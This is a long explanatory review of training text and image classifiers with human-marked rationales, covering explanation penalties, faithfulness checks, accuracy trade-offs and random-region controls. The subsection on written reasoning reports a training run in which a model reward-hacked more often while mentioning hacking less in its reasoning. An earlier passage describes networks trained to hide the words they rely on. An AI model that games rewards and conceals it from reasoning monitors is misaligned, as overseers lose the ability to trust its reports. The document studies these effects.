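There could still be a real effect, because Joshi and colleagues kept the penalty weight λ at 1 for every budget, and the best value may depend on how many sentences are marked. But the idea that the most useful sentences come first does not easily explain the whole curve. When sentences are ranked by attribution, each larger set contains the smaller ones. If the later sentences did harm, marking all the sentences should give lower accuracy than marking half, yet accuracy rose again at 100%.

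In the functional tests of single skills, however, only the classifier trained with all 6,920 marks did better than the one trained without any. What seems to be enough marks for one kind of new data may therefore be too few for another.

### Which sentences to mark

The evidence for choosing carefully which sentences to mark is somewhat stronger than the evidence for marking any particular number. Choosing sentences with low attributions beat random choice on product reviews, restaurant reviews and long film reviews at all three partial budgets. It also beat random choice on the edited IMDb reviews, where the classifier trained with 5% of sentences marked got every version of a review right for 81.6% of reviews, compared with 76.1% for random choice and 73.9% without marks. These comparisons aren't independent, because they test the same trained classifiers on different data. On the functional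 tests, no way of choosing was consistently best.

Choosing sentences with low attributions may work because no word in them strongly affects the classifier's prediction, so a person's marks add information it lacks. Choosing examples by low confidence is common in labelling, but it was unreliable here. Marking half the sentences this way lowered accuracy even on SST, from 94.2% to 87.1%.

Choosing a method by its accuracy on a development set, as is usual, would have missed this. On the SST development set, random choice had the highest accuracy of the five methods that Joshi and colleagues compared at 5%, and low attributions had the second lowest. Anyone without data from other sources would probably have picked random choice.

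### Marking evidence or labelling more examples

Marking evidence takes time that annotators could spend labelling. Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers on both tasks, using 200 SST sentences. On average, workers took 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 seconds to mark the evidence for a label already given, and 263 seconds to do both. Doing both took 1.9 times as long as labelling alone, close to the factor of two in the 2007 study of film reviews.

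One paper simulated different budgets, starting with 1,000 labelled sentences. One option was to mark the evidence in some of these sentences, and the other two were to add new sentences. The paper concludes that 30 minutes of marking (16 sentences) was worth about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 new labels) on other kinds of review.

Their results on the edited IMDb reviews make the comparison less impressive. The table shows the percentage of reviews for which the classifier got every version right, with the number of annotated sentences in brackets:

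| Annotation time | Marking only | Labelling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| 30 minutes | 72.2 (16) | 68.7 (13) | 65.2 (7) |
| 5 hours | 72.4 (163) | 71.6 (128) | 74.5 (68) |
| 24 hours | 73.4 (783) | 71.6 (615) | 70.7 (328) |
| 48 hours | 73.4 (see below) | 77.1 (1,229) | 78.7 (657) |

Thirty minutes of marking, 24 hours of labelling and no annotation at all give similar results here. The starting classifiers had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so none of the differences in the first four rows means much. Joshi and colleagues report that labelling also took at least 24 hours to make a noticeable difference on the other kinds of review. The comparison therefore measures labelling at the point where it is only starting to help.

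After 48 hours, labelling has the higher accuracy, but the figure for marking is doubtful. Joshi and colleagues give 1,556 marked sentences for this budget, although only 1,000 were available to mark. Marking's accuracy and standard deviation are also identical at 24 and 48 hours, both here and on the SST development set. The two rows probably describe the same classifiers, in which case the experiment doesn't show that marking stops helping after 24 hours.

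The early drops for labelling are also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers annotated differently from the people who made SST. But the workers seem to have annotated only the 200 timed sentences, while the larger training sets were sampled from SST. On the functional tests, 5 or 16 marked sentences reduced failures more than 163 or 783 did, which again looks more like chance than a real effect.

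The exchange rate depends heavily on the time per label, and 141 seconds is a long time to decide whether one short sentence is positive, so that figure may include reading the instructions or taking breaks. If an experienced annotator needed 20 seconds, 24 hours would yield 4,320 labels instead of 615. Practice would also make marking faster, but not necessarily by the same factor.

The marking time needed for agreement is easier to estimate. At 110 seconds each, the 35 sentences that gave UNIREX most of its agreement on SST would take just over an hour to mark, and all 6,920 would take 212 hours. The 872 development sentences used for tuning would take another 27 hours, so with only 35 training sentences, most of the work would go into checking the extractor.

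## Whether the model relies on the evidence it shows

An hour of marking can make a model's highlights look much more human. It is tempting to take this one step further:

1. Training on human rationales made the model's explanations agree better with people.
2. So the model now decides for reasons that people would accept.

The second statement follows from the first only if the explanation reflects the computation behind the prediction. There is little reason to assume this when a separate extractor produces the explanation. The assumption looks safer with an explanation penalty, which acts on the predictor's own attributions. But an attribution method that describes ordinary networks well may not accurately describe a network trained to optimise the method's scores.

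*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) gave an early reason to doubt that a model relies on the evidence it shows. It deliberately trained networks to give certain words little attention. The networks still relied on those words, and people found the resulting attention maps more believable. An explanation penalty pushes attention away from unmarked words in much the same way, though nobody who uses one intends to hide what the model relies on.

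### Measuring one network in several ways

Ferreira and colleagues tested the premise by penalising one attribution method during training and then measuring agreement with others. They trained BigBird on SST, with 15 runs for each version. The penalty acted on top-layer attention, attention rollout or gradient times input. They kept two more expensive methods for checking:

- ALTI combines the attention weights with the vectors that they act on, and adds up the contributions over all layers.
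- DecompX follows each word's contribution through every component of the network, including the feed-forward parts that ALTI leaves out. One version continues through the final classification layer.

Their agreement score is the area under the ROC curve, which differs from the AUPRC used for UNIREX. It equals the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked word in the same sentence. Random scores get 50, whatever share of the words people marked. These are the results on the SST development set, with the DecompX version that includes the classification layer:

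| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Penalty on gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

According to DecompX, the network relied on the marked words no more after the penalty than before, although top-layer attention alone would suggest that the penalty had worked very well. Top-layer attention was probably a poor guide to which words the network relied on even before the penalty. Its starting value of 35.6 was well below 50, so the last layer gave marked words less attention than unmarked ones, yet the network's F1 on the same development set was about 93.

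ALTI was the only check that changed noticeably under the attention penalty, by 5.5 points, which is more than the variation between runs would explain. This may not mean much, because ALTI includes the last layer, so a change there affects its scores even if the layers below stay the same. When Ferreira and colleagues trained networks on the attention penalty alone, with no labels, ALTI's agreement rose to 78.2 while DecompX's fell to 52.0.

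They also compared how each method ranked the words before and after the penalty. Two networks trained only on labels rank words somewhat differently because of their random seeds. With the attention penalty, only the ranking by top-layer attention changed clearly more than it does between seeds.

### How lower layers can carry other evidence

Attention in the last layer goes to positions in the sentence. By then, each position contains information that each lower layer has mixed in from other positions, as well as its own word.

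Take a network with two layers reading "A horror movie that lacks cohesion". In the lower layer, the position of "cohesion" gives 80% of its attention to "horror" and 20% to itself. In the upper layer, the position from which the network reads off the label gives all its attention to "cohesion". The two measures then give these scores:

| | "horror" | "cohesion" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 0 | 1 |
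| Rollout | 1 · 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 · 0.2 = 0.2 |

Top-layer attention matches what a person would mark, but most of the information came from "horror". (Real rollout also counts a direct link from each position to itself, which would shift the second row towards "cohesion".)

Information about "horror" can also reach the classifier through that direct link. The position that determines the label may have gathered this information in a lower layer, and the link carries it past the last layer's attention, even if that attention goes entirely to "lacks" and "cohesion".

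Training can do this by leaving the lower layers roughly unchanged and adjusting the last layer until the penalty is small. That fits the results of Ferreira and colleagues, who measured agreement at each layer and found that the attention penalty raised it only at the top.

Their derivation shows why rollout should be harder to satisfy in this way. Write *h<sub>l</sub>* for the representations at layer *l* and *a<sub>l</sub>* for the rollout scores up to that layer. Each layer's scores depend on the previous layer's:

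*a<sub>l</sub>* = ρ(*h<sub>l</sub>*, *h*<sub>*l*−1</sub>; *a*<sub>*l*−1</sub>)

Differentiating with respect to the network's weights θ gives two terms through the representations, plus

(∂ρ / ∂*a*<sub>*l*−1</sub>) · (∂*a*<sub>*l*−1</sub> / ∂θ)

The second factor contains the same kind of term for the layer below, and so on down to the input. A penalty on rollout therefore acts on the attention in every layer. A penalty on top-layer attention lacks these terms, so it can change the lower layers only through their effect on where the top layer attends.

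### Forcing agreement through the whole network

The penalty on rollout hardly changed anything, including rollout itself. When Ferreira and colleagues trained networks on the penalty alone, rollout's agreement reached 89.4, so the network was able to produce human-like rollout scores. It didn't do so in ordinary training because the penalty conflicted with the label loss, and the researchers chose their settings by that loss. When they raised λ in steps up to 100, the penalty term fell but the label loss rose, and it rose more for rollout than for top-layer attention.

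They then replaced the weighted sum with a constraint:

minimise *L*<sub>label</sub> subject to *L*<sub>expl</sub> ≤ *b*

Here *L*<sub>expl</sub> is the distance between attributions and marks, and the bound *b* is close to the lowest value that training on the penalty alone had reached. The weight on the penalty adjusts itself during training to enforce the bound. Agreement now looked very different:

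| Constraint on | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

With the constraint on rollout, agreement rose on every measure, including the two that weren't used in training. With the constraint on top-layer attention, agreement on that measure came close to its maximum, but agreement on DecompX didn't improve.

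The change had a drawback. The next table gives F1 on SST's test set and on four datasets that the networks were not trained on. "Penalty" refers to the ordinary weighted sum, and "constraint" refers to the version described above.

| Training | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
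| Penalty on rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Penalty on gradient times input | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Constraint on top-layer attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Constraint on rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Constraint on gradient times input | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The constraint on rollout lowered F1 by three points on SST and by two or more on Yelp, IMDb and Amazon. The drop on long film reviews is within the variation between runs. The last row is less reliable, because the model both satisfied the constraint and learned the task in only about one run in three, and the results on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 15 points.

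The ordinary penalties had slightly higher average scores than labels alone on all four new datasets. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the attention penalty's gains mainly to fewer bad runs. On long film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. The 2.1-point gain there is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the 0.7-point gain on Yelp is somewhat firmer evidence. Greater reliance on the marked words is unlikely to explain these gains, because measurements with DecompX showed no increase in it. Individual runs with higher agreement also did not tend to do better on new data.

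Some of the lost accuracy may reflect the training target or the crudeness of rollout, so it is too early to conclude that deciding as people do makes a classifier worse. The marks in SST come from people only indirectly, since annotators rated the sentiment of phrases and a heuristic converts those ratings into marked words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) puts the marked share at 46% of an average sentence. The constraint on rollout pushes the network towards giving all of those words the same score and all other words zero, which is a much stronger demand than relying mostly on sensible words. Ferreira and colleagues ask how much agreement is desirable, and in which parts of the network.

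Their experiments also cover only one pretrained network and one task. They think other tasks are unlikely to differ, but the experiments on images had mixed results. When Ross and colleagues penalised gradients on the planted grey squares, accuracy on images with random squares recovered completely, which means the network had stopped using their shade. In the clothing experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, the attributions moved to the garment but the network's behaviour hardly changed. A penalty can therefore change what a network relies on, but higher agreement on the penalised measure isn't enough to show that it has.

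### Training for faithfulness as well

One reply is to train for faithfulness and agreement together, as UNIREX does by adding losses for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If these losses are low, the prediction depends on the highlighted words in the sense that deleting them lowers the model's confidence, while deleting everything else leaves it high. Chan and colleagues don't claim more than this. They call measuring faithfulness an open problem and say their framework isn't tied to these two scores.

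The remaining gap is that users care about the prediction on the *full* text, while the losses compare it with predictions on fragments. Here are invented probabilities for a predictor that has learned to treat the two differently:

| Input | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| A horror movie that lacks cohesion | 0.95 |
| A horror movie that | 0.50 |
| lacks cohesion | 0.93 |
| A family movie that lacks cohesion | 0.40 |

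The rationale "lacks cohesion" has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.02, both very good. But changing "horror" to "family" in the complete sentence reverses the prediction, even though "horror" is not in the rationale. UNIREX trains the predictor on both full texts and fragments, so the predictor could in principle learn to behave this way. There is no evidence that it does, but good scores on the deletion tests would not rule it out.

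Even without special training, networks differ in how they handle fragments. Kamp and colleagues measured the sufficiency of human rationales for four networks on six datasets. BERT was generally more confident with the full text than with the rationale alone, while ModernBERT, a more recent network of similar design, tended to be less confident with the full text. The rationales were the same for both, so the difference must come from the networks. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the networks may react differently to missing words such as connectives. In one SST sentence, the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone gave a higher probability of "positive" than the whole sentence did, because the rest of the sentence was evidence for "negative". They conclude that sufficiency mainly measures the effect of the words left out.

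### Showing the predictor only the evidence

A stricter reply is to give the predictor nothing except the selected text. Many researchers describe such systems as faithful by construction. Write *m* = *g*(*x*) for the words that the extractor *g* selects from text *x*, and *f*(*m* ⊙ *x*) for the prediction from those words. Then for any other text *x*′ with the same words in the selected places,

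*f*(*m* ⊙ *x*) = *f*(*m* ⊙ *x*′)

If the selection is fixed, no hidden word can affect the prediction, and no penalty on attributions guarantees this. But *m* depends on the whole of *x*, so changing a hidden word can change which words the extractor selects, which can in turn change the label.

Suppose a review says that a film has "good acting" but "lacks cohesion". For a horror film, the extractor selects "lacks cohesion" and the predictor answers "negative". For a family film with an otherwise identical review, the extractor selects "good acting" and the predictor answers "positive". The genre decides the label, even though the predictor uses exactly what the user sees and a person would accept either phrase as a reason for its label.

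This failure is harder to spot than the one Liu and colleagues found, where the rationale for "positive" was a full stop, because here the displayed words look plausible. Human marks help prevent meaningless selections, but they help less here because an annotator might have marked either phrase. Chan and colleagues call the whole approach a heuristic. It also usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Checking with a method that training did not use

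Ferreira and colleagues put the third reply into practice. It is the easiest to add to an existing system because it doesn't change training. If agreement rises only on the supervised measure, as with top-layer attention, we have good reason to think that training has satisfied the penalty without changing what the network relies on. A rise on other measures is evidence of a wider change, but the strength of that evidence depends on the measures.

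Agreement scores from methods that share components can rise together, as those from ALTI and top-layer attention did. Even high agreement across several methods shows only that the marked words contribute heavily to the network's output, not that the network has learned to judge sentiment from them. Networks trained on the rollout penalty alone never learned from labels, yet their agreement was 89.4 by rollout, 88.2 by ALTI and 77.1 by DecompX, almost the same as for networks that also learned to classify.

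The methods used to check whether a model relies on its evidence also need testing. Ferreira and colleagues tested them by deleting the highest-scoring words (comprehensiveness) and by keeping only those words (sufficiency), and found that DecompX and ALTI did best. The networks they used were trained only on labels, so the results don't show whether the methods remain accurate for networks trained with a penalty. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) instead uses data whose relevant features are already known to test both attribution methods and systems that extract evidence before they predict.

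Ferreira and colleagues could not use their two best checks, ALTI and DecompX, on long film reviews because the computations took too long or ran out of memory. A check also becomes less independent if developers keep adjusting a system until it passes. The most direct test is to change the suspected shortcut and see whether the prediction changes, but this works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

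### When training acts on written reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer can develop a similar problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses reward hacking in a small run where training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was not part of any production model.

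During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46.

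In a comparable run after Google had stopped making the reasoning visible, the model's mentions of hacking stayed about constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure also caused the extra hacking, because it covers only what the model wrote. At the end, the model still made some mention of hacking in nearly two-thirds of the cases where it hacked, so its reasoning had become a worse guide to its behaviour but was still of some use.

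As with the attention penalty, training in the Google case could improve the explanation without improving the behaviour. But the Google case involved no human rationales. The training pressure discouraged one kind of statement without giving the model an example of a better reason, whereas human marks show a classifier which evidence to use instead. The explanation in the Google case also omitted something the model did, rather than an input word that influenced a label.

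Written reasoning also differs from attributions because a language model can use what it has written to work out its answer, while a classifier doesn't use its attribution scores to reach a prediction. Penalising the text may therefore change the answer as well as the explanation. Among the methods that use human reasons, the closest parallel is the reward that Wang, Wang and colleagues gave to judges whose critiques matched a person's main points. That reward also acts on text a model writes before deciding, but it encourages human-like points instead of discouraging an admission. A judge could learn to write those points and still choose its answer for some other reason, and neither the accuracy of its choices nor the match with human critiques would reveal this.

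## When human evidence helps accuracy and when it does not

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) note in *What to Learn, and How* that attempts to raise a model's accuracy by having it use the same evidence as people have mostly failed to produce significant gains. The reasoning behind these attempts is that people who do a task well presumably know which evidence matters, so a model that uses the same evidence should make fewer mistakes. This assumes that people mark the evidence they used, that the marked evidence is enough to decide the label, and that a model can use it as people do.

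### Whether people mark what they used

Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can report accurately on how they reach a judgement. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) applies this work to annotation. In one example, people deciding on admissions cite legitimate qualifications to justify a preference based on race.

Annotation projects don't usually ask annotators which evidence they used to reach their judgement. The 2007 film-review project asked for reasons to see or avoid the film, while another project asked annotators to highlight *all* words that reflected the sentiment.

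Eye movements offer a partial check on the words annotators highlight. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, de Langis and Kang (2022) tracked the eye movements of 20 people reading 90 short texts. The texts came in blocks of one style, with an occasional text in another, such as an impolite post among polite ones. They compared how long readers looked at each phrase when they did and didn't expect its style. The phrases identified this way overlapped with words that annotators had highlighted, but also included other parts of the texts. A longer look at a word doesn't prove that it decided the reader's judgement, so eye movements are only weak evidence of which words people use to judge style.

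Whether annotators mark the evidence they actually used may not matter much for accuracy. If "lacks cohesion" predicts a negative review, marking that phrase can help a classifier even if the annotator decided from the reviewer's star rating.

### Whether the marked words are enough

Carton and colleagues trained BERT on full texts and then tested it on the human-marked words alone. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

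| Dataset | Full text | Marked words only |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 |

Testing BERT on the marked words alone may underestimate how useful they are, because BERT never saw such fragments in training. When the researchers also trained it on marked words alone, accuracy on e-SNLI rose to nearly 100%, but this probably overestimates their usefulness. The e-SNLI annotators had different marking instructions for each label, so the pattern of marks can reveal the label.

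On MultiRC, the six-point gain is the net result of large effects in both directions. BERT got 26% of the examples wrong when given only the marked words, but it would have got 27% of those right from the full text. Restricting BERT to the marked words therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of all examples, and must have turned a wrong answer into a right one in about 13%. "Not enough" here means not enough for BERT. A person might still have answered correctly from the same words.

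Carton and colleagues then randomly dropped words from the MultiRC marks or added irrelevant ones. The advantage over the full text disappeared once they had dropped about 40% of the marked words, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Token F1 doesn't reflect this difference, because an extractor with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6 gets the same F1 as one with the figures reversed, although the first has already lost the whole advantage. Imitating the marks as exactly as possible may therefore not be the best way to raise accuracy.

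### Changing what the extractor learns

Based on these findings, Carton and colleagues tried four changes to a system that extracts a rationale and then predicts from it:

- **Weighting.** Missing a marked word costs more than including an unmarked one.
- **Whole sentences.** The extractor averages its word scores over each sentence and keeps or drops the sentence as a unit.
- **Tags.** The predictor reads the full text, with each word tagged as important or unimportant, so it can recover from the extractor's omissions.
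- **Selection.** Training ignores the marks on any example that the predictor gets wrong from the marked words alone.

With weighting, the loss for a text of *n* words is

*L* = *L*<sub>label</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1 + λ*r<sub>i</sub>*) · ℓ(*r<sub>i</sub>*, *r̂<sub>i</sub>*)

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise, *r̂<sub>i</sub>* is the extractor's score, and ℓ is the cross-entropy between them. With λ at 4, missing a marked word costs five times as much as before. The best combination for each dataset gave these results:

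| Dataset | Accuracy, BERT on full text | Accuracy, standard extractor loss | Accuracy, best combination | F1 against human marks, standard loss | F1 against human marks, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 46.5 | 57.1 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 68.4 | 81.2 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 58.7 | 59.6 |

The version with the three-point gain on MultiRC used weighting, whole sentences and tags. The gain is probably somewhat inflated because it compares the best of 72 versions with ordinary BERT. But in a regression analysis, each of these three changes accounted for 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the gain isn't just a result of picking the best version. The 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not significant.

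The experiment shows that the way a system learns from the human marks matters. It doesn't show that accuracy requires less agreement with those marks, since the best versions also matched them better than the standard one did. A drawback of the tags is that the predictor can read every word, so the displayed rationale no longer limits what it uses.

Selection made little difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, perhaps because it left the extractor with fewer marks to learn from.

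Work on larger language models also suggests that the training method matters. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compares several ways of training on rationales and finds that only one consistently beats training on labels alone. That method calculates separate losses for the label and the rationale, which keeps the model from learning the rationale at the expense of the label.

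### Whether sufficiency predicts the benefit

If some rationales contain too little information, a sufficiency score might identify the datasets where training on rationales is worthwhile. Kamp and colleagues tested this on six datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, e-SNLI, argument detection, and two tasks of finding grammatical phrases or names. They split the datasets into 14 task versions and fine-tuned BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on each, with and without a penalty on top-layer attention.

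Sufficiency here is the drop in the correct label's probability when only the human rationale is left, so a low score should mean an informative rationale. They measured the benefit of the penalty as the F1 with it divided by the F1 without it, so values above 1 are improvements:

| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or not, familiar topics | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
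| Sentiment (SST) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Hate speech, words any annotator marked | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Hate speech, words all annotators marked | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The penalty helped in six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model. The 22% improvement for ModernBERT only raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without any rationales.

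Sufficiency did not predict these benefits. For BERT, the correlation across the six datasets had the expected sign (−0.49), but with so few datasets it was far from significant (*p* = 0.33). For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent.

On individual examples, the relationship tended to be the opposite, and models were more often right when the full text added a lot to the rationale. This is partly due to the formula, because a score above 0.5 requires the full text to give the correct label a probability above 0.5, which makes the prediction correct.

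The two hate-speech rows are more useful in practice. Including every word that any annotator marked generally worked better than keeping only the words all annotators marked. This fits Carton and colleagues' finding that omitting words does more harm than including extra ones.

### Random regions that work as well as human ones

Even when training on human evidence raises accuracy, the evidence may not be the cause. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods for answering questions about images, HINT and SCR. Both penalise a network when its gradients rank image regions differently from people. The test set, VQA-CPv2, was designed to have different common answers from those in the training data, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly.

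Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. The figures are test accuracy in per cent:

| Regions the network learned to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions people found relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Regions people found irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| New random regions in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The human evidence contributed essentially nothing. Shrestha and colleagues argue that any such penalty interferes with fitting the training data, so the network loses its bias towards the answers that were common there. "No" was the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test. With HINT, accuracy rose from 41% to 65% on yes/no questions but hardly changed on other questions, apart from those with numerical answers. A network trained with a crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers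 towards zero, applied to just 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% accuracy.

On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT and SCR *lowered* accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

A comparison with an unpenalised network therefore isn't enough. The gain from human evidence has two parts:

human − none = (random − none) + (human − random)

Only 0.1 of HINT's total gain of 8.1 can be due to what people marked, and an experiment can't separate that part from the other 8.0 without a random-rationale control. Kamp and colleagues compared their penalised models only with unpenalised ones, so some of their gains may not be due to the rationales.

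Human evidence should also beat no evidence at all, since random marks can do active harm. The results of Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, pass both tests. Their method trains a network to answer correctly from the marked regions, to be uncertain when it sees only unmarked ones, to ignore changes in unmarked regions, and to match its attributions to the marks. On ordinary test data, accuracy was:

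| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 51.8 | 37.5 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 54.8 | 38.8 |
| VisFIS with random regions | 69.7 | 49.8 | 37.2 |

Five earlier methods, including HINT and SCR, mostly gave no improvement. Of the three datasets, only VQA-HAT has marks that people made for the purpose, by sharpening the parts of a blurred image they needed to answer the question. In the other two, the programs that generated the questions also identified the relevant objects. Those marks are cleaner than people's, and the gains were larger on those two datasets.

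VisFIS also complicates the idea that agreement raises accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, the average correlation between the network's attributions and the marks fell from 0.29 to 0.23 as accuracy rose. Across individual predictions, Ying and colleagues found that agreement went with correct answers only where the attributions were also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was correct about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12% of the time when it was lowest. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement made almost no difference.

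*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same control to written reasons by swapping them between examples in a language model's prompt. Reasons from other examples of the same task had mixed effects, while reasons from a different domain consistently lowered accuracy. A model may therefore get some of the benefit from reasons that fit the task but not the particular example.

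### Evidence that never reaches the model

A network can't use the evidence people marked if that evidence is missing from its input. Many question-answering systems receive a list of detected objects instead of the image. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that only 30% of their GQA training questions had all their relevant objects correctly detected. If the detector misses a cow, the network may be trained to rely on whatever nearby object was detected.

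Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and repeated the comparison. VisFIS raised accuracy by 2.6 points on test questions with complete evidence, compared with 1.6 points under the usual training. Over the whole ordinary test set, the gain was only 0.2 points, because most test questions still lacked some evidence. These results partly answer Shrestha and colleagues, whose networks may have had little chance to use the human regions.

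A model can select the relevant evidence and still give the wrong answer. For the false claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., the human annotators didn't mark the sentence naming Legendary's real owner. Carton and colleagues' best system selected that sentence but still predicted that the text supported the claim.

### Human maps that improved image recognition

The strongest case in favour comes from image recognition. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from ClickMe, a game in which a person selects the important parts of a picture while a neural network tries to recognise the object from those parts. Their penalty compares the network's gradient map *a* with the human map *r* at several resolutions *k*:

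λ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> ‖ *z*(*P<sub>k</sub>*(*a*))<sup>+</sup> − *z*(*P<sub>k</sub>*(*r*))<sup>+</sup> ‖

*P<sub>k</sub>* shrinks a map to resolution *k*, *z* puts both maps on a common scale, and the plus sign keeps only the areas of above-average importance. Images without a human map contribute only their label loss.

A vision transformer's agreement with the human maps rose from 29% to 73% of the level of agreement between people, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose by 4%. Two older convolutional networks improved similarly. A fourth network, EfficientNetB0, agreed much better with people but was hardly more accurate.

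The transformer also came to *use* the evidence more as people do, although nobody had trained it to. In a separate experiment, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. As more of the important pixels became visible, the penalised transformer's accuracy rose in a pattern closer to people's than the ordinary transformer's did.

This took nearly 200,000 human maps, thousands of times more than the 35 sentences used to train UNIREX to match human highlights. Fel and colleagues suspect that larger models would need even more. They compared their networks with ones trained only on labels, so their result doesn't rule out the effect that Shrestha and colleagues found. They checked their training settings against published accuracy for the two convolutional networks but don't mention doing so for the transformer. In a follow-up, *Adversarial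 alignment* (2023), raising the penalty's weight tenfold for one network changed accuracy only from 75.9% to 75.4%, which suggests that the exact weight isn't critical.

A more recent paper, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026), includes the missing control. Knights fine-tuned one vision transformer on maps of where people look in photographs, and another on the same maps assigned to the wrong photographs. The correct maps produced clearly better agreement with human gaze, but accuracy stayed the same. The equivalent procedure on a convolutional network lowered agreement and reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

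The kind of map may explain why Fel and colleagues saw a gain and Knights did not. People's eyes go to whatever interests them, whereas the ClickMe game encouraged players to mark regions sufficient for a network to recognise the object.

### Copying human mistakes

A model trained to copy human reasons may also copy human errors. Tan points out that people readily give explanations for wrong labels and for tasks they do badly. They also leave out biases they are unaware of, so the evidence they mark can make a biased decision look well founded.

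The risk depends on where the labels come from. Tan distinguishes tasks that emulate human judgement, such as deciding whether a review is positive, from tasks that discover something people may not know, such as the effect of a medical treatment. When a task emulates human judgement, the labels already contain people's mistakes, so the marks probably add little new error. In discovery tasks, the labels come from observed outcomes, and marks could steer a model away from real patterns that no annotator recognised.

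One reply is that imperfect reasons can still be useful. Tan accepts this for incomplete explanations, and the gains on MultiRC came despite marks that often misled BERT. Hartmann and Sonntag suggest filtering out invalid explanations, but Carton and colleagues tried a selection rule of this kind and it didn't work. Such a filter also selects human reasons based on whether the current model can use them, so it could discard a good reason and keep a biased one.

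Another way to handle bad human marks is to give the explanation penalty a moderate weight, so that the labels can still override them. Forcing closer agreement with the marks can reduce accuracy, as Ferreira and colleagues found. A moderate weight protects against mistakes that the labels contradict, but not against a bias that the labels share.

It is also hard to tell when a model's disagreement with people is a mistake. Fel and colleagues found that, among 84 networks, the most accurate recent ones agreed less with people about where to look. They think these networks are as likely to have surpassed people on ImageNet as to be exploiting shortcuts in it. If the networks have surpassed people, training them to match human maps could discard something useful. For discovery tasks, marking known shortcuts as "do not use this" is therefore safer than marking what people would use.

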